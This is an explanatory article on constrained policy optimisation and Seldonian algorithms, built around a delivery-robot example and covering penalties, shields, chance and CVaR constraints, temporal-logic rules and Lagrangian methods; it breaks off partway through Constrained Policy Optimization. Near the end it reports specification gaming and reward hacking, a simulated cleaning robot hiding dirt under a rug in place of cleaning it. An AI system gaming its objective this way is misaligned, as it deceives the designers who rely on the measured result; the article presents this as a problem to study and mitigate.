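# Writing safety conditions into policy optimisation as constraints, with Seldonian algorithms as the main example

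## Policies, value functions and safety constraints

Constrained policy optimisation is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to do a task as well as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm under a stated limit. Most of the work is in reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims only to make the reward large, so it does not account for any harm that the designers left out of the reward. Constrained methods add a condition and rule out any rule of behaviour that breaks it, however much reward it earns. Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, also limit the chance that training returns an unacceptable rule, and sometimes they return no rule at all.

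### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office in the same building. At each moment it is in some state, such as its position and sensor readings, and has a set of possible actions. One complete trip is an episode. At the depot the robot can turn into a short corridor where people walk or a long one that is always empty. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy could take the short corridor on every trip or on half of them. If the policy is a neural network or another formula with adjustable numbers, θ stands for those numbers, and training means changing θ.

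Suppose the designers award 10 points for a delivery and deduct 1 for every minute of travel. The short corridor takes two minutes and the long one six. The return, the total reward collected in one episode, is 8 by the short route and 4 by the long one. In longer tasks, designers usually multiply a reward received t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. These trips are short enough to set γ to 1.

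Chance enters both through the policy and through the surroundings, so researchers compare policies by their expected return. Two functions do the bookkeeping:

- V(s), the V-function, is the expected return from state s if the robot follows the policy from there on.
- Q(s, a), the Q-function, is the expected return from state s if the robot first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards.

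V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. For the robot, Q(depot, short) = 8 and Q(depot, long) = 4, so a policy that takes the short corridor with probability p has V(depot) = 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p. In a real corridor, the robot would face further choices, such as whether to slow down near a doorway, and Q(depot, short) would then depend on how the policy makes them. Many standard algorithms estimate Q from experience and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest values. Here, such an algorithm would learn to always take the short corridor.

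### A second signal for harm

This reward does not depend on the people in the corridor. Suppose the robot passes within half a metre of somebody on one in ten short-route trips and never on the long route. The designers can record a second signal, the cost, which is 1 for such a near miss and 0 otherwise. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, so the cost has its own value functions. V_c(s) is the expected total cost from state s under the policy, and Q_c(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. In the example, Q_c(depot, short) = 0.1, Q_c(depot, long) = 0 and V_c(depot) = 0.1p.

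Making the cost as small as possible would be a poor aim. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the safest policy is often extremely conservative, such as staying put. A robot that never leaves the depot has no near misses and delivers no parcels. The usual answer is to keep reward as the objective and turn the cost into a condition. A Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat as standard, the problem with one cost is:

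maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J(π) and J_c(π) are the averages of V and V_c over the states in which an episode may start, and d is the cost limit.

Let d be 0.05, or one near miss in twenty trips. If every trip starts at the depot, the condition becomes 0.1p ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most one half. Expected return rises with p, so the best permitted policy takes the short corridor on half the trips. Its expected return is 6, compared with 4 for a policy that never takes the short corridor.

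The best policy in a constrained problem may need to choose actions at random, which is never necessary in an unconstrained one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, works through a two-state example in which randomising beats every fixed choice. Szepesvári concedes that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation in practice, since it raises awkward questions of accountability when chance decides what a customer sees.

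The constraint also averages over starting states, so what it permits depends on where episodes start. Suppose half the trips begin at a second loading bay whose only route is empty. A policy that always takes the short corridor from the depot now has an average expected cost of 0.05 and meets the limit, although each trip through that corridor is as risky as before. Because the limit applies to an average, near misses still happen under a policy that satisfies it. Stricter forms exist, such as a bound that must hold at every step.

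### Penalty, constraint or filter

Designers of such a system can address safety in the reward, in the optimisation problem, or between the policy and the world.

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty of λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a fixed weight, and train as usual. For the robot, the short route is then worth 8 − 0.1λ and the long route 4. If λ is below 40, the best policy always takes the short route and breaks the limit. If λ is above 40, the best policy never takes the short route and gives up return that the limit would have allowed. At 40 the routes tie, so every mixture of them scores the same and the penalised reward does not single out the half-and-half policy. Szepesvári shows that this problem is general, because even with the right weight, the constrained solution is only one of many policies that maximise the penalised reward, and the others may violate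 the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that no single reward function that stays fixed over time can express a class of goals that includes constrained Markov decision processes.

A more practical problem is that nobody knows the right λ in advance. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) fitted a line to synthetic data on job applicants, with a penalty on the difference between the average prediction errors for two groups. Keeping that difference below 0.1 on average required a λ of about 4.9. Halving λ left the difference well above 0.1, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. The researchers could find 4.9 only because they had generated the data and could produce as much as they liked. The limit of 0.1, by contrast, is in the units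 of the prediction errors, and a user can choose it without any such analysis.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument for deep learning. In one of their examples, finding a penalty weight that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs, where a constrained method could do it in one. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a constraint level relaxes it visibly. Their objection applies only to non-negotiable requirements. When designers are willing to trade a harm against other goals, such as accepting a slightly noisier motor for a faster delivery, a penalty expresses their intention well enough.

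A filter leaves the trained policy unchanged and blocks particular actions before they take effect. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines one kind of filter, the shield, as a table or function that marks every pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. If no safe action remains, a default policy takes over. With a shield that rules out the short corridor whenever the robot's camera detects a person there, the half-and-half policy always takes the long way round on those trips. Engineers can run a shield on a finished policy, and many also run it during training. In the gridworld experiments of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training, while shielded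 learners earned high reward early with few violations.

Someone must supply a shield with at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) names this requirement as the method's main downside. The shield also has to stay on after training. In the experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies trained behind a shield caused more violations after it was removed than policies trained without one, as one would expect of a learner that never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves, however, that if a permanent filter prevents every violation and blocks no more than it must, a policy trained behind it converges to the best policy that the safety constraints allow.

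The discussion below covers the middle option, a constraint on the optimisation itself. A constraint requires less prior knowledge than a filter, because designers only need to measure harm when it occurs, without knowing beforehand which actions cause it. Unlike a penalty, it sets a limit on the harm a policy may cause.

### Two families of constrained method

An algorithm has to estimate J_c(π) from data, so a policy can appear to satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d when it does not. A robot that always takes the short corridor has an expected cost of 0.1, twice the limit, but there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten recorded trips include no near misses. The policy would then look perfectly safe. Two families of methods for the constrained problem treat this uncertainty differently.

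One family of algorithms limits expected cost during policy optimisation. These algorithms typically estimate cost value functions alongside reward value functions and use both to update the policy, for example by raising the weight on cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit d. If training succeeds, it settles on a policy with high return and an expected cost at or below d. The condition applies to the policy, and many of these methods do not address how likely a particular training run, on a particular batch of data, is to produce a policy that violates the limit.

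The Seldonian family starts from that further question. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, place the condition on the learning algorithm:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable; for the robot, it could be J_c(π) − 0.05. The number δ is the largest acceptable probability of returning an unacceptable policy. This probability is over random draws of the training data. A given policy either meets the limit or does not, but a different batch of recorded trips might have led the algorithm to a different policy. With δ = 0.01, engineers who collected fresh data and repeated the training many times should expect no more than about one run in a hundred to return a policy over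 the limit. The drawback is that the algorithm may find too little evidence for any policy, and then it returns "No Solution Found".

The original Seldonian algorithms test whole policies against this inequality, rather than building it into each update of a Q-function. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes their forerunner, which uses part of the data to pick one candidate policy and the rest to test whether that candidate is good enough to return. The paper notes that any method that learns from a fixed batch of data could propose the candidate, and it mentions two that rely on Q-functions, but the test is a separate step and does not depend on how the candidate was chosen. The reinforcement learning algorithm in the 2019 paper has no Q-function. It takes a short list of candidates (strictly, probability distributions over policies),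 estimates from old records how much reward and how much harm each would produce, removes those without sufficient evidence of safety, and returns the most promising of the rest, if there are any.

The two families should therefore be treated separately. An estimated cost below d does not bound a constrained learner's chance of error at δ. A Seldonian algorithm does not check individual actions the way a filter does. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states that such an algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that another algorithm has already trained.

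### History and name

The constrained Markov decision process predates Seldonian algorithms. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which also established that the best policy may have to be randomised. The Seldonian line began with a 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, which could guard only against policies whose expected return falls below a baseline set by the user. Their 2017 preprint introduced the general framework, in which users define undesirable behaviour themselves, with examples in regression (predicting a number) and reinforcement learning. *Science* published an expanded version, which added classification, in November 2019, three years after the manuscript was first submitted. The project's software page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, dates the introduction of Seldonian algorithms to the *Science* paper, but the preprint already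 contained both the definition and the name. The name honours Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas and colleagues (2019) explain that Seldon lives in a universe where the three laws of robotics failed to control machines adequately because they made no allowance for probability, and that Seldon's own great problem would probably have required probabilistic constraints.

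## Turning a safety condition into a formula

Designers who want a robot not to hurt people have to define a quantity they can estimate from recorded data, then set an upper limit on it. They can do this in several ways, which permit different policies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. All seven have the form "maximise expected return subject to f(π) ≤ 0" and differ only in the function f.

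### Deciding what to count

Designers begin by choosing an event or quantity to record. For the delivery robot, they could record collisions with people or near misses. Collisions are rare, so a learner would have few examples to learn from, and each might be an injury. Near misses are more frequent and come earlier. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot trained this way. Each time step with an obstacle inside a danger distance was recorded as 1, and the episode ended at a shorter collision distance. The drawback is that the limit then applies to closeness, which is only a stand-in for injury. A yes-or-no measure also gives a brushed sleeve and a broken leg the same weight, unless the designers record severity as well.

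In UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial by the developers of Seldonian algorithms, the user labels each recorded outcome 1 if it is undesirable and 0 if it is not. This is easy for finished episodes but harder for an algorithm that predicts numbers, because there are infinitely many possible predictions. In that case, the user has to supply a function that does the labelling.

The period a safety condition covers matters as much as the event it limits. A robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision on each trip has a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision over 1,000 independent trips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Within an episode, a discount factor shrinks late harms just as it shrinks late rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*,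 leave discounting out when they limit the probability of failure, on the grounds that future threats are often as important as the current one. Some quantities have a natural period. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use has to stay below the charge in the battery until it reaches a charging station.

Designers also have to decide whose harm to count, since an average over everybody can look good while one group bears most of the errors. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from entrance exams. Three standard algorithms tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers required the average errors for the two groups to be within 0.05 of each other, and their own algorithms met this constraint with a probability of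 about 95 per cent. For yes-or-no predictions, a tutorial from Seldonian ML, the project's software site, instead requires the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's to be at least 0.9. If half of the men receive a positive prediction, at least 45 per cent of the women must too. Designers cannot determine from statistics which formula is right. The 2019 paper covers five definitions of fairness for such predictions, and each of the two existing fairness methods tested for comparison violated at least one of them.

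Users can type formulas of this kind into the software. UMass credits Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the 2019 paper, with an interface for combining named quantities, as in |MSE_Male − MSE_Female| − 1, where MSE is the average squared prediction error. The program computes a confidence interval for each quantity, then applies the formula's arithmetic to the intervals. If the intervals are 2.0 to 2.4 for men's error and 1.8 to 2.1 for women's, the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.6, its absolute value between 0 and 0.6, and the whole expression between −1 and −0.4. The upper end is below zero, so the data support the condition.

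The user must also choose how much harm to tolerate. To make this choice easier, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend yes-or-no costs. The average cost per step is then the share of time in which the behaviour occurs, so a user can ask for a simulated character to spend at most 1 per cent of its time in lava. With other cost functions, it can be hard to know whether a limit of 20 is strict or generous. Roy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers had to train an unconstrained policy first to find out what range of costs was typical.

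### The main forms of constraint

Let C be the total cost of an episode, which can vary between episodes. Policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and no cost in the rest.

The most common constraint limits expected cumulative cost:

E[C] ≤ d

This is the condition J_c(π) ≤ d in another notation. A and B both have an expected cost of 1, so both pass a limit of 1. About half of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list use this form, largely because the cost then has the same mathematical structure as the return, so the same value-function methods apply. Its weakness is that it does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones with the same expected cost. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, add that a policy can violate safety in every episode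 and still satisfy the limit if the violations are small enough. They consider this unsuitable for tasks such as driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode goes badly:

Pr(C > c) ≤ β

Here c is the cost above which an episode counts as a failure, and β is the largest acceptable probability of failure. Let c be 10 and β be 0.1 per cent. Policy A passes, because its cost never exceeds 1. Policy B has a 1 per cent chance of a cost above 10, ten times the limit, and fails. The choice of c can reverse this ranking. If any cost at all counts as a failure, A fails in every episode and B in only one out of 100. (β describes what happens in repeated episodes under one fixed policy, whereas the Seldonian δ describes what happens in repeated training runs.)

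If the harm is entering a forbidden state, the condition becomes Pr(s_t is unsafe at some step t) ≤ β. Designers can sometimes express this as an expected cost. If an episode effectively ends at the first unsafe state, a single undiscounted cost of 1 has an expected value equal to the probability of failure, as *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. If the episode continues, designers can count the unsafe steps. The expected count is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it at or below β is enough to meet the condition. In Chen and colleagues' version, a 100-step episode with β = 1 per cent requires an expected 99.99 per cent of steps to be safe.

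This substitute is stricter than it needs to be. A policy that enters the forbidden area in 0.5 per cent of episodes, and spends ten steps there each time, meets the 1 per cent chance constraint. But its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.05, five times what the substitute allows. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a method that accepts any bounded function of a whole episode as the constraint, including a direct chance constraint. They used it to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

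Chance constraints ignore how bad a failure is. If the rare cost of policy B rose from 100 to a million, Pr(C > 10) would still be 1 per cent. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that averages the cost over the worst episodes. With a confidence level α between 0 and 1, Chow and colleagues define it as:

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

For α = 0.99, this is the average cost in the worst 1 per cent of episodes. Policy A has a cost of 1 in all of them, so its CVaR is 1. For policy B, setting u to 0 gives 0 + 1/0.01 = 100, and no other value of u gives less. The constraint CVaR_0.99(C) ≤ 10 therefore permits A and rules out B. Some papers instead use α for the share of bad episodes, which would be 0.01 here.

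Kushwaha and colleagues list uses for CVaR constraints in finance, stock control and medicine, where the cost is the number of adverse events. In robotics, He and colleagues compared their CVaR-constrained method with six others across ten navigation scenarios. A method that limits expected cost had the lowest average cost, 1.17, and collided in 4.0 per cent of runs. Their own method had a higher average cost, 1.52, but collided in only 1.7 per cent. The CVaR constraint alone cannot explain the lower collision rate, because an older method that also limits CVaR collided in 24 per cent of runs.

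CVaR is still an average, but over fewer episodes. A policy that has a cost of 10,000 in one episode out of 10,000 has the same CVaR_0.99 as policy B, since that episode makes up only a hundredth of the worst 1 per cent. CVaR also takes a lot of data to estimate, because only ten of every 1,000 recorded episodes fall in the worst 1 per cent.

A limit at every state does away with averaging over time:

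c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at every step t, with probability 1

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, describe such limits geometrically. The designer gives each measurement a permitted range, such as a speed between 0 and 2 metres per second, or draws a more complicated region with straight edges, and then excludes the obstacles. A policy counts as safe if, from every permitted starting state, the system stays inside the region with a stated high probability. Because the condition applies to each starting state, the safety of starting from a second loading bay with an empty route could not offset the risk in the delivery robot's short corridor.

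Such a limit is hard to satisfy in practice. A robot one metre from a wall may be inside the permitted region but moving too fast to stop. Goodall and Belardinelli's method therefore assumes that engineers can supply a backup controller and a set of states within which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually increase safety but reduce reward. This kind of limit also does not restrict the total that builds up over time. A worker whose exposure to a chemical stays just under the limit at every moment may still absorb a harmful dose over a year.

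All these forms require an absolute number. When nobody can justify one, designers can require a new policy to be no worse than the present one, θ₀:

g(θ) = E[C | θ] − E[C | θ₀] ≤ 0

Thomas and colleagues use this form in their insulin-dosing experiments, with low blood sugar as the harm. If the user labels outcomes as undesirable or not, g becomes the difference between two probabilities, and the user can later replace the second one with a fixed limit. The present policy always satisfies the constraint, so the problem always has a solution. But if the present policy is harmful, the constraint allows the same amount of harm to continue. The constraint also can't detect differences that the compared quantity doesn't capture. If A is the present policy and B is the proposal, B passes because their expected costs are equal. Repeated updates can also loosen the limit. If each new policy may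 cause one more near miss per 1,000 trips than the last, 50 updates can raise the limit by 50 near misses per 1,000 trips.

### Conditions about order and memory

Suppose a hospital robot must never enter the kitchen (B) after it has been in the waste room (A). The cost functions above depend only on the current state and action. If the state records only the robot's position, they assign the same cost to entering the kitchen whether or not the robot has visited the waste room, so they can't distinguish a forbidden entry from a harmless one.

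The solution is to add a record of the past to the state. Let m be 0 at the start of the episode and change to 1 when the robot enters A. The new state is the pair (s, m), and the cost is 1 if the robot enters B when m = 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule can now be written as an ordinary constraint in any of the forms above. The policy can also depend on m, so it can send a clean robot through the kitchen and a contaminated one around it.

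For more complicated rules, researchers write the condition in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The kitchen rule is □(A → □¬B), or "always, if the robot is in A, then from that moment on it is never in B". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with arrows between them. Here the stages are "A not yet visited", "A visited" and "rule broken", and the current stage replaces m. *TGPO* (2025), which handles tasks with deadlines, adds the time, the number of goals reached so far and a flag for each constraint showing whether it still holds.

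*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) derives both the constraints and the goals from the automaton. The program finds the stages from which the task can no longer succeed. It forbids whatever would lead into those stages and takes the next goals from the remaining arrows. The constraints can therefore change during an episode. In one task, a simulated robot had to stay out of a region only until it reached its first goal. The method completed this task in 60 to 98 per cent of test episodes, depending on the robot, while two earlier methods for temporal logic never exceeded 3 per cent.

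The same researchers tested which form of limit works better with such rules. Their standard method predicts the lowest safety value the robot will reach in the rest of the episode, and permits only actions that keep this value above a limit. They compared it with a version that predicts the sum of future costs. On tasks with safety conditions, the success rate was 75.4 per cent with the lowest value and 4.6 per cent with the sum, even with the best of the four cost limits they tried. This suggests that when a single violation is enough to fail, predicting whether one will happen is easier than predicting a total. However, the comparison covers only one algorithm in simulated open spaces, so it does not show that summed costs are worse in general.

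Including a record of the past in the state can also turn one form of constraint into another. Suppose an episode must never have more than three near misses. If the state includes how many are still allowed, the total stays within three exactly when no step has more near misses than that number, so a limit on the total becomes a limit at every step. Wachi and colleagues prove the general version, with discounting. CVaR constraints need a similar record. Chow and colleagues add the cost so far to the state, because the best action near the end of an episode may depend on it.

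Each added record makes the learning problem larger, and ten independent yes-or-no records can multiply the number of states by 1,024. The record also depends on the robot's sensors, so m stays at 0 if they fail to detect that the robot has entered the waste room.

### Several constraints at once

Real tasks usually have more than one condition. With K costs, the requirement is J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k from 1 to K, and each added constraint can only shrink the set of permitted policies. Roy and colleagues tested how much harder it becomes to find good policies with fixed penalty weights as conditions are added. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time and, 99 per cent of the time each, staying out of lava and avoiding running out of energy. They tried seven weights for each condition. With the first condition alone, many of the seven weights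 gave a policy that met the condition and still did the task well. With two conditions, two of the 49 combinations did so, and with all three, none of the 343 did.

Sometimes no policy satisfies every constraint. Under its near-miss limit, the delivery robot can take the short corridor on at most half of its trips. Suppose the office also requires an average delivery time of at most three minutes. The average is 2p + 6(1 − p) minutes, where p is the share of trips through the short corridor, so p would have to be at least three quarters. The robot can meet either requirement alone, but not both. If the office accepts an average of four minutes, only p = 1/2 meets both requirements.

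*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) lets the user rank the constraints in advance, and when they conflict the optimiser relaxes the lower-ranked one. Reversing the ranking changed which constraint it relaxed. An optimiser that put constraints ahead of the task but did not rank them could produce movements that satisfied every constraint without doing anything useful. The researchers therefore write progress on the task as another constraint, so that it can be ranked too. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a similar order to learning from recorded data, reducing each safety cost in turn before improving the reward.

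Seldonian algorithms do not relax their constraints. If the constraints conflict, the algorithm should return "No Solution Found", but the result doesn't include a reason, so the user cannot tell whether the requirements are impossible or there is too little data. UMass lists this among the open problems.

### A checklist for a proposed constraint

Four questions expose most of the weaknesses described above before any training begins.

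- Can someone measure it? The data must register the harm every time it happens. If the delivery robot's camera faces forwards, near misses behind it never enter the cost, and the estimate will be too low.
- Are there enough data? To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure has a probability below 0.1 per cent, engineers need about 3,000 independent episodes under the policy without a single failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a limit of 1 per cent, about 300 are enough.
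- Do the units mean something to the person who sets the limit? A building manager can have an opinion on one near miss in twenty trips. Few people could have one on a limit of 25 for a discounted sum of squared braking forces.
- Could a policy satisfy the constraint and still do the harm? With a near-miss distance of half a metre, a robot that rushes past people at 51 centimetres has a cost of zero.

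The last question is the hardest to answer, because designers must think of loopholes before a learner finds them. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that earned reward for every floor cell that its sensor did not register as dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. After training, it covered two pieces of dirt and carried none to the bin. A constraint on the number of cells that register as dirty would have had the same loophole.

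Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt the robot covered and 1 for any piece it still held at the end. In this environment, the sensor's total gain always equals the number of deliveries plus this cost, so limiting the cost to zero would leave delivery as the only way to gain. Osei trained with a fixed penalty instead of a limit. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it finished the episode carrying a third piece. The cost fits exactly because Osei designed the environment and knew both loopholes. A real building may have other loopholes that nobody has listed, and some harms can't be expressed as a formula.

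A sound constraint also does not fix a faulty reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a learner can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot could avoid colliding with anyone in the room and still cover a mess with a rug instead of cleaning it up.

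## Solving the constrained problem with value functions

Once designers have written a safety condition as a formula, an algorithm has to find the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy it. A small example shows how the main methods do this. A system makes a single choice in each episode. Action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, and the cost limit d is 0.25. A policy that chooses A with probability p has an expected return of 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and an expected cost of p. Return rises with p, which can be at most 0.25, so the best permitted policy chooses A a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 5.5.

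### A linear programme over visit frequencies

If engineers know exactly how the environment responds to every action, and it has few enough states to list, they can solve the problem exactly. Instead of searching over policies, they search over how often an episode visits each state and takes each action there. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, set this out for episodes of fixed length. Let q(s, a) be the probability that an episode reaches state s and takes action a there. The same place at two different time steps counts as two states, so an episode visits each state at most once. With rewards r and costs c, the problem is:

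maximise Σ q(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ q(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

The sums run over all states and actions. The frequencies must also be ones that some policy could produce, so at every time step they must add up to 1, and the frequency of leaving a state must equal the frequency of arriving in it. If 30 per cent of a robot's episodes reach the lobby at step 5, the frequencies of the actions it takes there at that step must add up to 0.3. The known transition probabilities then determine how often each of those actions leads to each next state.

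These expressions are all weighted sums of the unknown frequencies, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. Dividing q(s, a) by the sum of q over all actions in state s gives the probability with which the policy should take action a in that state. In the two-action problem, the programme maximises 10q(A) + 4q(B) subject to q(A) + q(B) = 1 and q(A) ≤ 0.25, which gives q(A) = 0.25.

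The multiplier λ is the rate at which the best return rises as the cost limit rises. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best return from 5.50 to 5.56, so λ is 6 units of reward per unit of permitted cost.

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) point out that the linear programme is practical only with a complete description of the environment and a small state space. A robot that steers by camera, for example, has neither a complete description of its environment nor a small state space. Most methods therefore estimate value functions from experience and use them to improve the policy a little at a time.

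### Adjusting the price of cost

The Lagrangian method charges the learner a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)]

Q_r is the Q-function for reward and Q_c the one for cost. While λ is fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which it maximises Q_r − λQ_c. A typical algorithm repeats these steps:

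1. Run the current policy and estimate Q_r, Q_c and the expected cost J_c.
2. Shift the policy towards actions with a higher Q_r − λQ_c.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for harm, rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. It can't go below zero, since a negative multiplier would reward harm. Researchers also call this a primal-dual method because it alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). The method needs few changes to existing code. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm often used to train neural-network policies.

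The two-action problem shows why a multiplier λ can lead to the right answer. For a given λ, the best the learner can do is max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.25λ. This is 6.25 at λ = 5 and 6 at λ = 8, and its lowest value is 5.5, at λ = 6, which is the return of the best permitted policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this lowest value equals the best permitted return for a broad class of policies, and approximately equals it for sufficiently flexible parametrised policies such as large neural networks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap between the two values. The linear programme helps to explain why they agree here, since the same problem is linear in the visit frequencies. They can differ if the policy must meet the limit in the worst of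 several possible environments, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a gap remains for every λ.

Finding the right λ doesn't fully determine the policy. If λ stays below 6, the learner always chooses A and breaks the limit. If it stays above 6, the learner always chooses B and earns 4. At exactly 6 the actions tie, as the delivery robot's routes did at 40, so λ alone doesn't settle how often to choose A. The constraint settles this, because step 3 compares the policy's cost with the amount permitted.

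That comparison also makes the learner oscillate between A and B. Let η be 1 and suppose λ has reached 5.9. A is then worth 10 − 5.9 = 4.1, slightly more than B, so the learner chooses A. Its cost of 1 is 0.75 over the limit, so λ rises to 6.65. B is now better, and its cost is 0.25 under the limit, so λ falls to 6.40, 6.15 and 5.90 over the next three rounds, and the learner returns to A. Neither A nor B is the policy the user wants, but the learner chooses A in one round out of four, so a mixture of the policies from a full cycle is the best permitted policy.

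A smaller η shrinks the swings in λ but slows the response. Starting from λ = 0, a learner with η = 1 chooses A eight times in a row before λ reaches 6, and a learner with η = 0.1 chooses it eighty times. Neural-network policies usually change gradually instead of switching between extremes, but they also oscillate, because the multiplier works like a running total of past violations. It keeps growing until the cost falls to the limit, and by then it is often too high.

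Several methods make the Lagrange multiplier respond faster. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes PID Lagrangian, a 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that adds terms for the current size of the violation and for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop with an unknown disturbance, which a controller estimates and offsets. It shows that the classic and PID updates are special cases of this approach.

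Wu and colleagues instead add a quadratic penalty, which subtracts a further (μ/2)(J_c − d)², with μ > 0, from the objective when the cost differs from the limit. In the two-action problem at λ = 6, the objective becomes 5.5 − (μ/2)(p − 0.25)², which has a single maximum at p = 0.25. This removes the tie, so the learner can settle on the right mixture.

The example also shows why users find a limit easier to choose than a weight. The critical value of λ is 6 whether the user would accept A in 10, 25 or 50 per cent of episodes, so the user can't express that preference by choosing λ. The critical value also depends on the rewards. It would double to 12 if the reward for A rose to 16, but a limit of 25 per cent of episodes would mean the same as before.

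### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian learner raises the price only after its cost has gone over the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. From recent episodes, their algorithm, CPO, estimates two gradients at the current parameters θ_k: g, the direction in which return rises fastest, and b, the same for cost. It then solves a simplified problem:

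maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k) subject to J_c(θ_k) + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ d, with θ inside a trust region

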